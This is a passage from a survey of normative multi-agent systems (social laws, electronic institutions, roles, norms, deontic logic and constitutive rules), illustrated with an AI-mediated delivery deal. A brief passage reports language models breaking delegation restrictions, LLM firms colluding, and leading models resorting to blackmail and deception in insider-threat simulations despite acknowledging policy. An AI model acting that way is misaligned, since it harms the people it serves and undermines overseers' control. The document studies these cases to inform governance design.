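# Institutions, roles and commitments as a way to specify and constrain AI agents

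## Institutions, norms and roles in multi-agent systems

A software agent is a program that acts in some environment on someone's behalf and chooses its own next step. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system in an environment where it can act autonomously to meet its design objectives. The opening paper of the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), from the British artificial intelligence society AISB, adopts this definition. Autonomy here means that the system controls its own behaviour and internal state. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in one environment, where each can help or hinder the others. Examples include robots that share warehouse aisles and AI assistants that buy and book things for different companies.

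Researchers on normative multi-agent systems study how rules can coordinate AI agents, the way contracts and house rules coordinate people. Their main tool is the institution, a set of roles and rules that exists separately from the agents taking part in it.

Suppose a buyer wants 100 units of a part, has a budget of 1,000, and will accept as few as 80 units. A supplier offers 90 units at 10 each. The total is 900, so the offer meets both of the buyer's limits. A carrier commits to delivering the goods by an agreed date. Each of the three firms has an AI agent acting for it, and each agent comes from a different developer. The agents settle the deal in a few messages. Then a road closes, so the truck will arrive late.

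Nobody has misbehaved, but the firms could still disagree about several questions. Does the carrier's message about the closure change the delivery date, or only report a fact? Can the buyer's agent agree to a later date by itself, or does a person in the purchasing department have to agree? If the 90 units arrive two days late, who owes what to whom? The answers depend on rules that all three firms share, so more intelligent agents would not settle these questions.

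### Why regulate the interaction and not the agents

The problem is older than language models. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) posed it with robots. A project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with a hundred or so mobile robots, and members of the department would each program their own. To prevent collisions, the paper proposed a social law, which is a restriction that everyone adopts in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. Each programmer gives up some plans and in return can count on what other people's robots will do. This is a compromise between two alternatives. A single programmer could write the code for every robot, but no one person controls them all, and every arrival or departure would mean reprogramming all of them. Or everyone could program freely and let the robots resolve conflicts as they meet, through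 negotiation or a central controller, but then the robots would have to negotiate at every step or the controller would be swamped with appeals.

They worked this out on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. If the robots cannot sense each other, a law can prevent collisions by sending every robot along one fixed snaking loop through all the cells. Each robot then reaches any goal in a number of steps that grows with *n*², but the routes can be needlessly long. On a 10-by-10 grid, a robot that wants the cell just behind it must make 99 moves. If the robots can see others one cell away, a better law can lay one-way streets over the grid, with a first-come, first-served rule at the junctions, and the robots can plan routes close to the shortest. The rules a law can sensibly impose therefore depend on what the agents can do. Shoham and Tennenholtz also give the everyday example of a ban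 on dropping rubbish in public places, which presupposes agents that can recognise rubbish and public places.

Their guarantee holds only if every programmer obeys the law, which may be a fair assumption within one department. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow, and that the theory had neglected this. For example, the supplier's developer has no reason to build an agent that volunteers bad news to buyers.

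In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt call a multi-agent system open when outsiders do not know how its members work inside, the members need not share a goal, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. Members may break the rules by accident or because they benefit from it. Artikis and his co-authors therefore write rules only about behaviour that others can observe. For example, a buyer's firm can check whether a dispatch notice arrived by Tuesday, but not whether the supplier's agent intends to ship.

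This restriction lets the same rules cover different kinds of agents, since a rule about dispatch notices applies equally to a hand-written script, a language model and a human clerk. It also means the rules cannot catch bad faith that leaves no observable trace.

### The basic concepts

A *norm* is a rule stating what the holder of a role must, may or must not do, and under which conditions. "Once the buyer has accepted, the supplier must hand the goods to the carrier by Monday" is a norm. It differs from an ordinary constraint in a program because the supplier can break it. Computer scientists were slow to allow for such violations. The AISB volume quotes a 1993 complaint by John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, two founders of a workshop series on the logic of obligation, that specifications usually just ruled out illegal behaviour. Such a specification gives no guidance when illegal behaviour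 occurs anyway, as with the late truck, which is the case that matters in the delivery example.

Norms attach to *roles*, which are positions that have duties and powers whichever agent fills them. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) defines a role as a set of constraints that an agent ought to follow once it agrees to play that role in a group. If the carrier replaces its agent with a newer model, the duties of the carrier role don't change.

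The terms capability, permission and institutional power separate three ideas that ordinary language often conflates. A *capability* is something an agent is able to do, and a *permission* is something the norms allow it to do. *Institutional power* is the ability to change what is true within an institution by an act that the institution recognises. Artikis and colleagues illustrate this power with a chairperson who closes a meeting by banging the table with a mallet. Anyone in the room can bang the table, but the meeting continues if the person who does so lacks the power to close it. The chairperson's bang closes the meeting because a rule makes it count as closing the meeting. Facts that exist only through such rules, like a sale or a closed meeting, are *institutional facts*.

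In the delivery example, the carrier's agent can send a message that reads "new delivery date: Friday". Unless the rules give carriers the power to change dates, the message only passes on information and the old date stands. An agent can also have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Suppose the shared rules let any agent in the buyer role place orders of any size, but the buyer's own firm forbids its agent to spend more than 1,000. If the agent orders goods for 1,200, the sale is valid even though the agent has broken a norm. Someone who models only permissions will wrongly conclude that the order never happened. Artikis and colleagues stress that power and permission have no fixed relation. In some systems, having a power implies permission to use it, while in others a designer has good reason to forbid its use.

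A *commitment* is an obligation in which a debtor owes a creditor an outcome once some condition holds. Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* explains commitments through the fish auction in Blanes, a Catalan port. The auctioneer calls out falling prices for a box of fish until a buyer says "mine". Inside the auction hall, that word commits the buyer to take the box and pay for it. The commitment is credible because the auction house checks buyers' credit before letting them bid. When the buyer's agent accepts the supplier's offer, the supplier owes the buyer 90 units and the buyer owes the supplier 900. The road closure does not cancel either debt, so somebody still has to fulfil, release or amend each one.

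### Institutions and organisations

Authors disagree about what the word "institution" covers. Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, in *Modeling Agent Institutions*, trace the disagreement to the social sciences. For the economists Douglass North and Elinor Ostrom, institutions are conventions, and organisations are the bodies that put them into practice. Herbert Simon took institutions to be organisations, including their rules and procedures, although he too excluded the individual members. For Fornara and colleagues, an institution concerns what can be done, while an organisation concerns who does it.

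De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, makes the same distinction more formally. An institution is a set of norms, and an organisation is an instance of an institution, a concrete collection of individuals working together for some purpose. Hübner and colleagues also make the distinction, but they call the rules an "organisational specification" and the population of agents living under them an "organisational entity". Noriega acknowledges that he uses "institution" more loosely. People often call the firm that guarantees the rules an institution, and he extends the name to the software that implements them.

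The strict usage is worth keeping because it helps whoever has to repair a system tell faults in the rules from faults in the organisation that runs them. Suppose the three agents met on an online marketplace, and the buyer's agent was never told about the road closure. If the marketplace's rules contain no duty to report delays, the institution is at fault and needs a new norm. If the duty exists and the carrier's agent complied, but the company running the marketplace lost the message, the organisation needs fixing and the rules can stay as they are. A different company could also run the marketplace better under the same rules.

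### From traffic laws to a research programme

The next advance after social laws came from modelling fish auctions. De Vos dates the approach to Noriega's 1997 thesis, which led to Fishmarket, a software version of the Blanes auction. Building it revealed problems that human auctions don't have. Software bidders react so fast that the designers had to adapt the auction clock. Two agents with the same strategy can keep bidding at the same instant forever, so the rules need a way to break ties. A later system, MASFIT, let remote buyers send agents to bid in several real fish auctions at the same time, alongside the people in the hall.

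Noriega and his colleagues generalised this into *electronic institutions*. Agents in these institutions act only by sending messages, and a message has an effect only if it fits the rules for the sender's role at that moment. The agents can reason in any way, as long as they can communicate. Two tools followed. Designers specify the roles and protocols in ISLANDER, and AMELI runs the resulting institution and mediates between the agents.

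Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems*, objected that ISLANDER locks interactions into rigid protocols and leaves agents no room for autonomous behaviour. Organisational models, a second family of work, are meant to prescribe less. In MOISE+, which Hübner and colleagues presented in 2002 with a football team as the example, the designer describes the team's structure (who has authority over whom, how many coaches there may be) separately from its functioning (the rehearsed plays, broken down into goals). A third, "deontic" part links the two by stating which roles may or must take on which tasks. The goalkeeper is allowed to start the attacking play, and once it starts, the backs, the leader, the midfielders and the attackers must join in.

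OperA, the other well-known model, grew out of *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies*, by Dignum, Meyer and colleagues. Virginia Dignum's dissertation, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), developed it in full. It has three layers. An organisational model sets out roles and rules of interaction without mentioning any particular agent. A social model assigns actual agents to the roles, each under a contract that records how it will play its part. An interaction model holds the agreements those agents then make with one another. For the delivery, the first layer would contain the role "carrier", the second this carrier's agent and the terms on which it joined, and the third the promise to move these 90 units.

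The field took its present name in April 2005, when the first symposium on normative multi-agent systems met in Hatfield, England. In *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) compare the definition from that meeting with one agreed at a second workshop in 2007. Under the 2005 definition, agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and the system specifies how far agents may change those norms. The 2007 definition lists mechanisms for representing, communicating, creating, modifying and enforcing norms and for detecting violations, among other things. Boella and colleagues interpret the change as a move away from a legal view, in which norms are imposed from above, towards one in which norms emerge from interaction. When the 2007 participants voted on scenarios for the next generation of systems, more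 than half chose social settings such as virtual communities and the online world Second Life, while fewer than a fifth chose electronic commerce under a central institution.

The same editorial ranks systems by how much control agents have over the norms. At level 1, the designer imposes norms and the system enforces them automatically, as with the robots' traffic laws. At level 2, norms are explicit, so agents can refer to them when they communicate and negotiate. At level 3, agents can add and remove norms under the system's rules. Levels 4 and 5, where norms create first a social and then a moral reality, were still research goals in 2008. The delivery needs level 2 and a little of level 3, because the three firms make new norms for each other whenever they sign a contract.

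### Why language models brought the approach back

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) recall in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that many people regarded agent research as a niche before language models. They warn that developers of the new agents risk "reinventing the wheel" by ignoring decades of earlier work. Several papers from 2026 do draw on that work. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance framework for large populations of AI agents, builds openly on electronic institutions, MOISE+ and OperA. A second paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), traces its approach to social laws and tests whether a published set of rules can stop language-model "firms" from colluding in a simulated market. Researchers are thus again considering commerce under a central institution, the unpopular option in the 2007 vote.

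One reason is that language models have made open systems the norm. Bădică and colleagues call the model at the core of a language-model agent a black box, because its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. The classic argument for regulating agents from outside was that you cannot inspect other people's agents. That argument now also applies to a firm's own agents, since the firm cannot fully inspect them.

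Another reason is that the older methods required somebody to translate each norm by hand from ordinary language into logic. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents language models as a way to avoid this work, because they can reason about a norm as written and take the situation into account. However, Bădică and colleagues point out that natural language is ambiguous, and that formal languages were used partly to prevent misreadings. For example, two agents can infer different deadlines from "deliver promptly".

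There is also experimental evidence that the rules around an agent change what it does. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave language models the same delegation tasks under different rule systems. The models broke a restriction on passing material to another organisation in 46 of 384 runs with no institution in place, and in none with a detailed written rule. The models were mostly cheap ones, well behind the best of late 2026, and the tasks were short and tightly structured. The numbers will therefore not carry over to other settings, but such a large difference in the same models' behaviour under different rules is still hard to dismiss.

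Agents do, to some extent, develop norms of their own. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for institutions covering agents across the whole internet, describes agents that challenge risky proposals and caution their peers without being told to. It argues that such habits remain unreliable, inconsistent and hidden from human overseers until formal institutions give them a structure. That seems right for three firms with 900 at stake, because the buyer cannot work out who pays for the delay from a habit of politeness among agents.

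The most serious doubt about the revival is that the older theory assumed researchers knew the mechanism by which a norm would affect an agent. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) notes that researchers on normative multi-agent systems knew this because they built their own agents. With language models the mechanism may be unknown, and the paper concludes that the field's definition cannot be used to study norms in them. The objection applies more to some parts of the older work than to others. A sanction that works by lowering an agent's payoff deters only an agent that responds to payoffs, and experiments are needed to show whether a given language model does. But a rule about who has the power to change a delivery date does not depend on a theory of the agent's mind. Designers can therefore borrow the older work on roles, powers and records with some confidence, but the older predictions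 about whether agents will comply need new tests.

### The order of the design work

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues give a general order for building an institution in OMNI, a framework that combines OperA with HARMONIA, an earlier model of norms. The designer begins at an abstract level with the organisation's values, objectives and surroundings. At a concrete level these become norms and roles, and at the implementation level they become procedures that software can run. In a commercial setting, the firms usually already have contracts, policies and trade customs, so the designer starts from existing text and considers values when choosing between two rules that would both work.

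| Step | What it produces | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Turn written rules into structured norms | A list of norms, each with a role, an action, a condition and a deadline | The supplier's duty to hand over 90 units by a set day |
| Specify institutional acts | Constitutive rules, which turn ordinary events into institutional facts | Which message from the buyer's agent makes a sale |
| Define roles and match them to capabilities | Role descriptions, and a grounding that maps roles, actions and objects to actual agents, behaviours and things | Whether the carrier's agent can find out where the truck is |
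| Provide for commitments | A ledger (the authoritative record), with rules on who has the standing to release a debt | Who can agree to a later date |
| Choose rules by the values they serve | A reasoned choice between candidate rules | Whether a road closure excuses the carrier |
| Check how people in different places read the rules | Agreed local meanings for disputed words | What "promptly" means to each firm |
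| Decide how to secure each norm | An instruction, a block (regimentation) or detection with consequences (enforcement) | Whether the system refuses an order above 1,000 or reports it afterwards |
| Test the whole | Evidence of what the institution guarantees, and with which agents | The same purchase again, with a false delay report |

Each step can lead to changes in the others. A test may reveal a missing norm, and a duty to report a truck's position is pointless if the carrier's agent cannot locate the truck. Laws and contracts also change. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues observe that when norms are left implicit in a chain of past design decisions, it becomes very hard to find everything in the software that a new regulation affects. They propose keeping the norms explicit at every level. Even then, De Vos notes, it is technically difficult to prove that the procedures at the bottom level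 are consistent with the norms at the top.

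## Turning written rules into structured norms

Suppose the contract between the three firms in the delivery example contains this clause:

> Conforming goods are due at the buyer's warehouse by Wednesday. If delivery is delayed, the buyer must receive prompt notice, or a late charge of 45 applies.

People in the trade would know roughly what to do with this clause, but a program would not, because the clause doesn't even specify who has to deliver. Before software can check compliance, someone must decide who owes what, when each duty begins and what happens after a breach.

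### The institutional grammar

Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), a political science paper, proposed a common syntax for the statements that make up an institution, which can be used to structure written rules. Ostrom (2005) revised it and named five fields: attributes, deontic, aim, conditions and "or else" (ADICO). Later versions separate the object of an action from the action itself, which gives ABDICO (the B comes from "object"). Frantz and Siddiki's *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) also splits the conditions into activation conditions, which determine when the norm applies, and execution constraints, which limit how the actor may carry out the action.

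The clause contains two duties, which need separate entries because the carrier can breach one and fulfill the other. An asterisk marks each field where the drafter had to choose an interpretation.

| Field | What goes in it | Duty to deliver | Duty to give notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who must, may or must not act | The carrier* | The carrier* |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not | Must | Must |
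| Aim | The action or outcome | Bring to the buyer's warehouse* | Report |
| Object | What or whom the action affects | 90 conforming units* | The delay, to the buyer's agent* |
| Condition (activation) | When the norm applies | Once the supplier has handed over the goods* | Once the tracking record shows arrival after Wednesday* |
| Condition (execution) | Limits on how to do it | By 18:00 on Wednesday* | Within four hours* |
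| Or else | What follows a breach | Nothing* | The carrier must pay the buyer 45* |

The attribute matters most for the late truck. If the drafter had written "the supplier", the supplier would be in breach on Wednesday evening, even though its agent handed the goods over on Monday as agreed. Leaving the field empty would also be wrong, because an empty attribute field in Ostrom's grammar means "all members of the group", so the buyer would owe itself the delivery. An empty condition field likewise means "at all times and in all places".

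The drafter can state the aim as an action or an outcome. Ostrom's example of an outcome is a village rule that animals must not trample the irrigation channels, which leaves each villager free to use a fence, a rope or a herdsman. The delivery duty also specifies an outcome, so the carrier can send the goods by rail if the road closes. A duty to "drive the goods to the warehouse" would not allow this. Ostrom requires either kind of aim to be possible and avoidable, because a norm can't guide anyone towards something they cannot do or cannot avoid doing.

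"Delay" could begin when the road closes, when the carrier's agent learns of the closure, or when Wednesday has passed. Waiting until Wednesday has passed would make the notice nearly useless. The firms probably meant something closest to the second reading, but nobody outside the carrier can see what its agent has learned, so the drafter tied the start of a delay to a tracking record that all three firms can read. The drafter set "prompt" at four hours, though another drafter might have chosen one hour or a day. "Conforming" stays unchanged in the table because deciding which goods conform requires a constitutive rule.

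The words "failing which" could refer to the missing notice or to the late delivery. On the first reading, a carrier that warns the buyer in time owes nothing for arriving on Friday, while on the second it owes 45 whether or not it gave warning. The table uses the first reading, so it states no consequence for breaching the duty to deliver.

Some information has no obvious place in the grammar. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists the properties that norms have in work on multi-agent systems. Most match an ABDICO field, but the list also includes rewards for compliance and an expiration condition. The delivery duty needs an expiration condition because, without one, the carrier might still owe the 90 units after the buyer has cancelled the order and bought the parts elsewhere.

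Not every text needs such detailed analysis. *Governance in Practice* (2026), a study of how open-source software projects describe their roles, sorts the documents under four headings (scope, privileges, obligations, and criteria for promotion or demotion) without breaking down every sentence. That approach would suit a description of the carrier role but would be too coarse for a clause on which 45 depends.

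### Shared strategies, norms and rules

Crawford and Ostrom sort statements into three types by the fields they contain. A *shared strategy* has only an attribute, an aim and conditions, as in "the person who placed the call calls back if the line drops". A *norm* adds a deontic, as in "if you use the microwave, you must clean up your own mess". A *rule* also has an "or else", such as a fine for the villager whose animals trample the channels. Their "norm" is narrower than the sense used so far, which also covers statements with an "or else".

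An "or else" in a contract makes a rule in this sense only if it meets Ostrom's three requirements. The group must have decided on the consequence collectively, another norm must change what somebody may or must do after a breach (for instance, by making an optional payment mandatory), and somebody must have the task of monitoring. The late charge meets the first two because the firms agreed to it and the carrier must pay it after failing to give notice. It fails the third until the firms name someone to compare the tracking record with the messages. Frantz and Siddiki represent the whole arrangement as linked statements, in which a consequence can have its own "or else". In their example, organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else the certifier must suspend or revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation.

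Ostrom uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why the type matters. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get *c* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0, with 1 > *c* > *d* > 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A shared strategy can change that only through expectations about later rounds. A norm changes the payoffs by adding δₒ for the pride or good reputation of obeying it and subtracting δ_b for the guilt or shame of breaking it. Against a cooperative partner, cooperating then gives the higher payoff if *c* + δₒ > 1 − δ_b. Under a rule, the defector also pays a fine, provided that the monitor and the enforcer do their jobs.

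For an AI agent, the internal part of these δ terms is whatever its training produced, and the other two firms cannot inspect it. The duty to deliver by Wednesday has an empty last field, so it depends entirely on such terms and on the carrier's reputation. A buyer who knew this would probably ask for a late-delivery charge too.

### Must, may and must not

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has three basic operators: O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden. Each is definable from any of the others. With ¬ for "not" and *a* for an action:

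- F*a* = ¬P*a*. A forbidden act is one that the agent may not do.
- O*a* = ¬P¬*a*. An obligatory act is one that the agent may not omit.
- P*a* = ¬O¬*a*. A permitted act is one that the agent has no duty to omit.

Software can therefore store every norm with a single operator and recognise that "the carrier must report delays" and "the carrier may not leave delays unreported" are the same norm.

English is less precise than the logic above. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), which describes a system that learns norms from plain sentences, points out that "must" expresses both causal and normative necessity. "The truck must cross the bridge to reach the warehouse" describes a physical constraint, while "The truck must arrive by Wednesday" states a norm. A program that confuses the two will treat a detour as a violation. The paper also argues that "may" and "can" in an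 instruction usually mean "optional", whereas in the logic above everything obligatory is also permitted. If "the buyer may refuse late goods" means only that refusal is not forbidden, a second norm could still oblige the buyer to refuse them. If it means that refusal is optional, the second norm would contradict the first.

Ostrom, following the economist John R. Commons, argues that a permission becomes a right only when somebody else has a matching duty. For example, "The buyer may inspect the goods before signing" is of little use if the carrier's driver may leave after two minutes. To give the buyer a right to inspect, the drafter has to add a norm that requires the carrier to wait for the inspection.

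### Duties that arise from a breach

The duty to give notice matters only when the delivery has already gone wrong. Philosophers call duties of this kind contrary-to-duty obligations, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how much trouble they cause. Chisholm's example was a man who ought to go to help his neighbours. The same structure appears in the delivery, with *d* for "the carrier delivers on Wednesday" and *n* for "the carrier sends notice of a delay":

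1. The carrier ought to deliver on Wednesday: O(*d*).
2. It ought to be that if the carrier delivers on Wednesday, it sends no notice of a delay: O(*d* → ¬*n*).
3. If the carrier does not deliver on Wednesday, it ought to send notice: ¬*d* → O(*n*).
4. The carrier does not deliver on Wednesday: ¬*d*.

A purchasing manager would readily accept all four sentences, but they produce a contradiction in standard deontic logic, the simplest system. One of its principles is that if A ought to be the case, and it ought to be that A implies B, then B ought to be the case. Applied to lines 1 and 2, this gives O(¬*n*), so the carrier ought to send no notice. Lines 3 and 4 give O(*n*) by ordinary logic. An axiom of the system excludes contradictory obligations. A program that reasoned this way would conclude that the carrier is obliged both to notify the buyer and not to notify the buyer.

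The obvious repairs don't work, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. Dropping the axiom leaves the conflicting duties in place, and in these logics a single such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 2 as *d* → O(¬*n*) makes it follow from line 4, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the norm no longer adds anything. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬*d* → *n*) makes it follow from line 1, which also implies absurd norms such as "it ought to be that if the carrier is late, it burns the goods".

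A more promising repair introduces conditional obligation, O(B/A), meaning that B is obligatory given A. Lines 2 and 3 become O(¬*n*/*d*) and O(*n*/¬*d*), and neither yields a duty until its condition is settled. In the version by José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002), the carrier *ideally* ought to deliver and send no notice, but *actually* ought to send notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that Carmo and Jones leave unclear which meaning should guide action. It treats the two duties as the same kind of duty, holding at different times, which fits the contract well. Until the road closes, the carrier's agent should work towards delivering on Wednesday, and once the tracking record shows that this is no longer possible, it should write to the buyer.

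Norm languages for running systems can avoid the paradox by not using the general logic. *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) uses no deontic operators. It writes an obligation as "if agents have sent these messages, then these other messages must follow", with time stamps to fix the order. A program that works this way applies the notice norm when its trigger occurs, and it never combines lines 1 and 2 into a duty of silence. It can keep the missed delivery on record as a breach in the meantime. However, it draws few conclusions beyond those somebody wrote down.

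### Checking that agents can obey all the norms

A set of norms can be faulty even if each one makes sense alone. Suppose the carrier's contract with the supplier contains a confidentiality clause, written by someone who worried about losing customers:

- *Notice*: if the tracking record shows a delay, the carrier must inform the buyer within four hours.
- *Confidentiality*: the carrier must not send the buyer any message about the shipment before it arrives.

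When the road closes, the carrier's agent will break one of these whatever it does.

Esteva and his co-authors developed a way to find such faults before any agent joins. Agents in an electronic institution act only through messages, so a complete run of the institution is a dialogue. The designer specifies each activity as a graph whose arrows are labelled with the messages agents can send at each point, and every path from start to finish is a possible dialogue. *Integrity norms* forbid certain combinations of messages, such as the carrier writing to the buyer before arrival. *Obligations* require certain messages to follow others. An institution is norm consistent if at least one possible dialogue breaks no integrity norm and leaves no obligation pending. The check searches the possible dialogues until it finds one that meets both conditions.

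In general, this is a problem in first-order logic, where a search for a proof may never end. It becomes decidable if the agents, dates and quantities each come from a finite list, but the search time still grows exponentially in the worst case. If each message names one of 3 agents, one of 7 days and one of 100 quantities, there are 2,100 possible messages and about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible dialogues of five messages. Esteva and colleagues suggest using techniques from constraint programming to make the search more efficient. A designer can also shorten the lists, for example by replacing exact quantities with "enough" and "too few".

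The definition requires only one compliant dialogue, so it can miss conflicts that arise only after certain events. The institution with the conflicting pair above passes because in one dialogue the truck arrives on time, no notice is due and the carrier keeps silent. Yet nobody can comply once the road closes. The designer can find such conflicts by repeating the check for each event of concern, considering only dialogues in which that event occurs. When every dialogue must include a delay, the search finds no compliant one, which reveals the conflict. The firms could then exempt delay notices from the confidentiality clause, or have the carrier tell the supplier and the supplier tell the buyer.

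### Formal norms and norms in plain language

With language models, a designer could skip all of this and paste the contract into each agent's instructions, but would lose some advantages of older knowledge-based systems, which reason from explicit "if-then" rules. Bădică and colleagues describe how developers of those systems can add a rule to the store, rely on its staying there and trace every conclusion back to the rules behind it. Developers can't do this with a language model. A norm in its instructions affects only the current conversation, so the firm has to supply it each time, and changing the model itself requires costly retraining.

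But formal rules are brittle. A knowledge-based system fails when a case falls outside its rules, and entering its knowledge by hand is slow, a problem known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". If the buyer's warehouse floods and the driver unloads next door at the staff's request, the carrier has breached its duty according to the table above. An agent that reads the clause in natural language could recognise that the buyer got what it asked for. But the same freedom to interpret would also let the carrier's agent decide that a notice sent after two days was "prompt" under the circumstances.

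The evidence on whether language models obey written norms is mixed. In Abdullah X's delegation experiment, a detailed written rule reduced violations to zero. But in simulations of insider threats, leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often resorted to blackmail and deception when these looked useful, even while acknowledging that they were violating policy. *Institutional AI*, the governance framework for large agent populations, cites this result as a reason not to rely on prompts to control agents. The results may differ because the simulations put the models under pressure to misbehave and the delegation tasks mostly did not.

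A formal norm lets a separate program detect a breach without asking the agent, though it would not have stopped the blackmail, since an agent that ignores a sentence can ignore a formula too. This suggests keeping the norm both as a structured entry and as a sentence. The structured entry is authoritative, and a program uses it to check senders, deadlines and amounts. The agents receive the sentence, and they or a person judge words like "conforming" that no program can check. The asterisks in the table show where the two versions differ.

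### Letting the agents form norms

All of this assumes that people write the norms. An alternative is to let agents work them out together. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), tested this with language models that share a fishing lake. Each round, an agent chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches α*eR*, where *R* is the stock of fish and α the efficiency of fishing. It then consumes a fixed amount and starves if its wealth falls below zero. The remaining fish reproduce, slowly in a "harsh" version of the lake (growth rate 0.2) and quickly in a "rich" one (0.6). To avoid testing whether models remember the textbook answer, the researchers give the agents no table of payoffs, unlike in most earlier experiments. The agents have to infer the effects of fishing from what happens.

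After fishing, agents can give up some of their own resources to punish one another, and they see how well some of the others have done. Each agent then proposes a norm in a short sentence, they all vote, and every agent receives the exact text of the winning norm for the next round. Some agents start with an altruistic belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", others with a selfish one such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". A society collapses when the fish stock runs too low or any agent starves. The experiment tested seven models, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds.

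In the harsh lake, societies of larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while societies of smaller models collapsed early whether or not they did. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often came close to the 50-round limit and outlasted every other model, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off at around 30 rounds. Some altruistic societies of smaller models starved while fish were plentiful because they caught too little, so a generous norm can be unsuited to its environment even when agents vote for it.

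Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models with parts of the set-up removed. With neither voting nor information about others' success, societies lasted about 16 rounds on average. With only the information, they lasted about 18, since agents tended to imitate whoever had just made a large catch. With only the vote, they lasted about 27, or about 38 if the agents had started out selfish. A shared, explicit norm thus did more than imitation to sustain societies, though not with GPT-4o, whose societies lasted only about 17 rounds with the vote alone.

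These societies met only some of Ostrom's tests. They decided on norms collectively, but the norms had no "or else", because no agent had a duty to monitor and each chose whether and whom to punish without measuring anyone's catch against a limit. The setting also differs from a purchase. The fishing societies could learn over dozens of rounds, and many collapsed while learning, whereas the buyer needs to know who pays for a delay before the first truck leaves. Voting looks more useful for filling gaps in a written framework among firms that trade every week, for example to settle how many hours "prompt" should mean.

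Even then, the outcome would depend on which developers' models take part. In the rich lake, the choice of model explained about 28% of the variation in survival time, compared with 2% for the mix of altruistic and selfish agents. Models from the same provider also tended to show similar levels of agreement among their agents' norms. If the carrier switched to another developer's agent, the norms the three agents had voted for might change, while a written duty to report within four hours would stay the same.

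## Specifying which events count as institutional acts

The carrier's duty to deliver begins once the supplier has "handed over" the goods, and it covers only "conforming" units. No sensor detects handover or conformity. A camera can record that a truck stopped at a gate, and a server can record that one program sent another the word "accept", but a norm applies only after somebody has decided what those events count as.

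### Brute facts and institutional facts

The philosopher John Searle contrasts institutional facts with brute facts, which hold whether or not any institution exists. For example, it is a brute fact that a piece of paper has ink on it, but an institutional fact that the paper is a twenty-euro note. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle gives the rules behind institutional facts the form "X counts as Y in context C". Some rules regulate an activity that would exist without them, as a speed limit regulates driving, while constitutive rules create the activity. Nobody could put a king in check before the rules of chess defined which positions count as check.

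These rules can build on one another. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering a sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and making certain promises counts as entering a legal contract. In the delivery example, some bytes count as a message from the buyer's agent, the message counts as an acceptance, and the acceptance counts as concluding a sale. A fault at one level affects every level above it, so if an impostor sent the bytes, there is no acceptance or sale.

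Norms have nothing to apply to without constitutive rules. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which employees may enter the office, but the software has only a record that somebody has signed a contract. The permission covers nobody until a constitutive rule makes signing count as becoming an employee. Similarly, if no rule defined a sale, a norm that the supplier must hand over the goods after a sale would never apply, and the supplier could neither obey nor break it.

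Constitutive rules also keep norms short. A norm about "delivery" doesn't have to list gates, loading bays and neighbouring warehouses, and the firms can change the definition in one place. This creates a risk, because anyone who can edit the definition can change every norm that uses the word.

Searle admits two kinds of exception to the formula, and both matter to a designer. People sometimes confer a status without any rule, as when colleagues treat Sally as the boss by refusing to decide anything until she arrives. AI agents could do the same. If the buyer's and supplier's agents always wait for the carrier's agent before they set a date, the carrier has gained a status that no rule gives it.

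Other institutional facts have no physical object behind them. Searle once counted a blip on a bank's computer disk as money. The philosopher Barry Smith objected, in their exchange *The Construction of Social Reality*, that nobody can buy anything with a blip, which only represents money. Searle takes much the same view in his article, that most money exists only as a representation in the bank's records. The same question applies to the firms' ledger. If an entry *is* the sale, deleting it ends the buyer's debt, but if it only represents the sale, the debt survives and somebody has to restore the entry.

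### From an event to an obligation

King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, a doctoral dissertation, works out the formal steps. King's framework extends InstAL, a language for specifying institutions that De Vos and colleagues developed. An institution in this framework has a state, which is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. Constitutive rules come in three forms:

- An event counts as another event in a context (InstAL writes "generates").
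- An event starts or ends a fact ("initiates" or "terminates"). The fact then persists until another rule changes it.
- A fact counts as a further fact ("when"), but only for as long as the first fact and its context hold.

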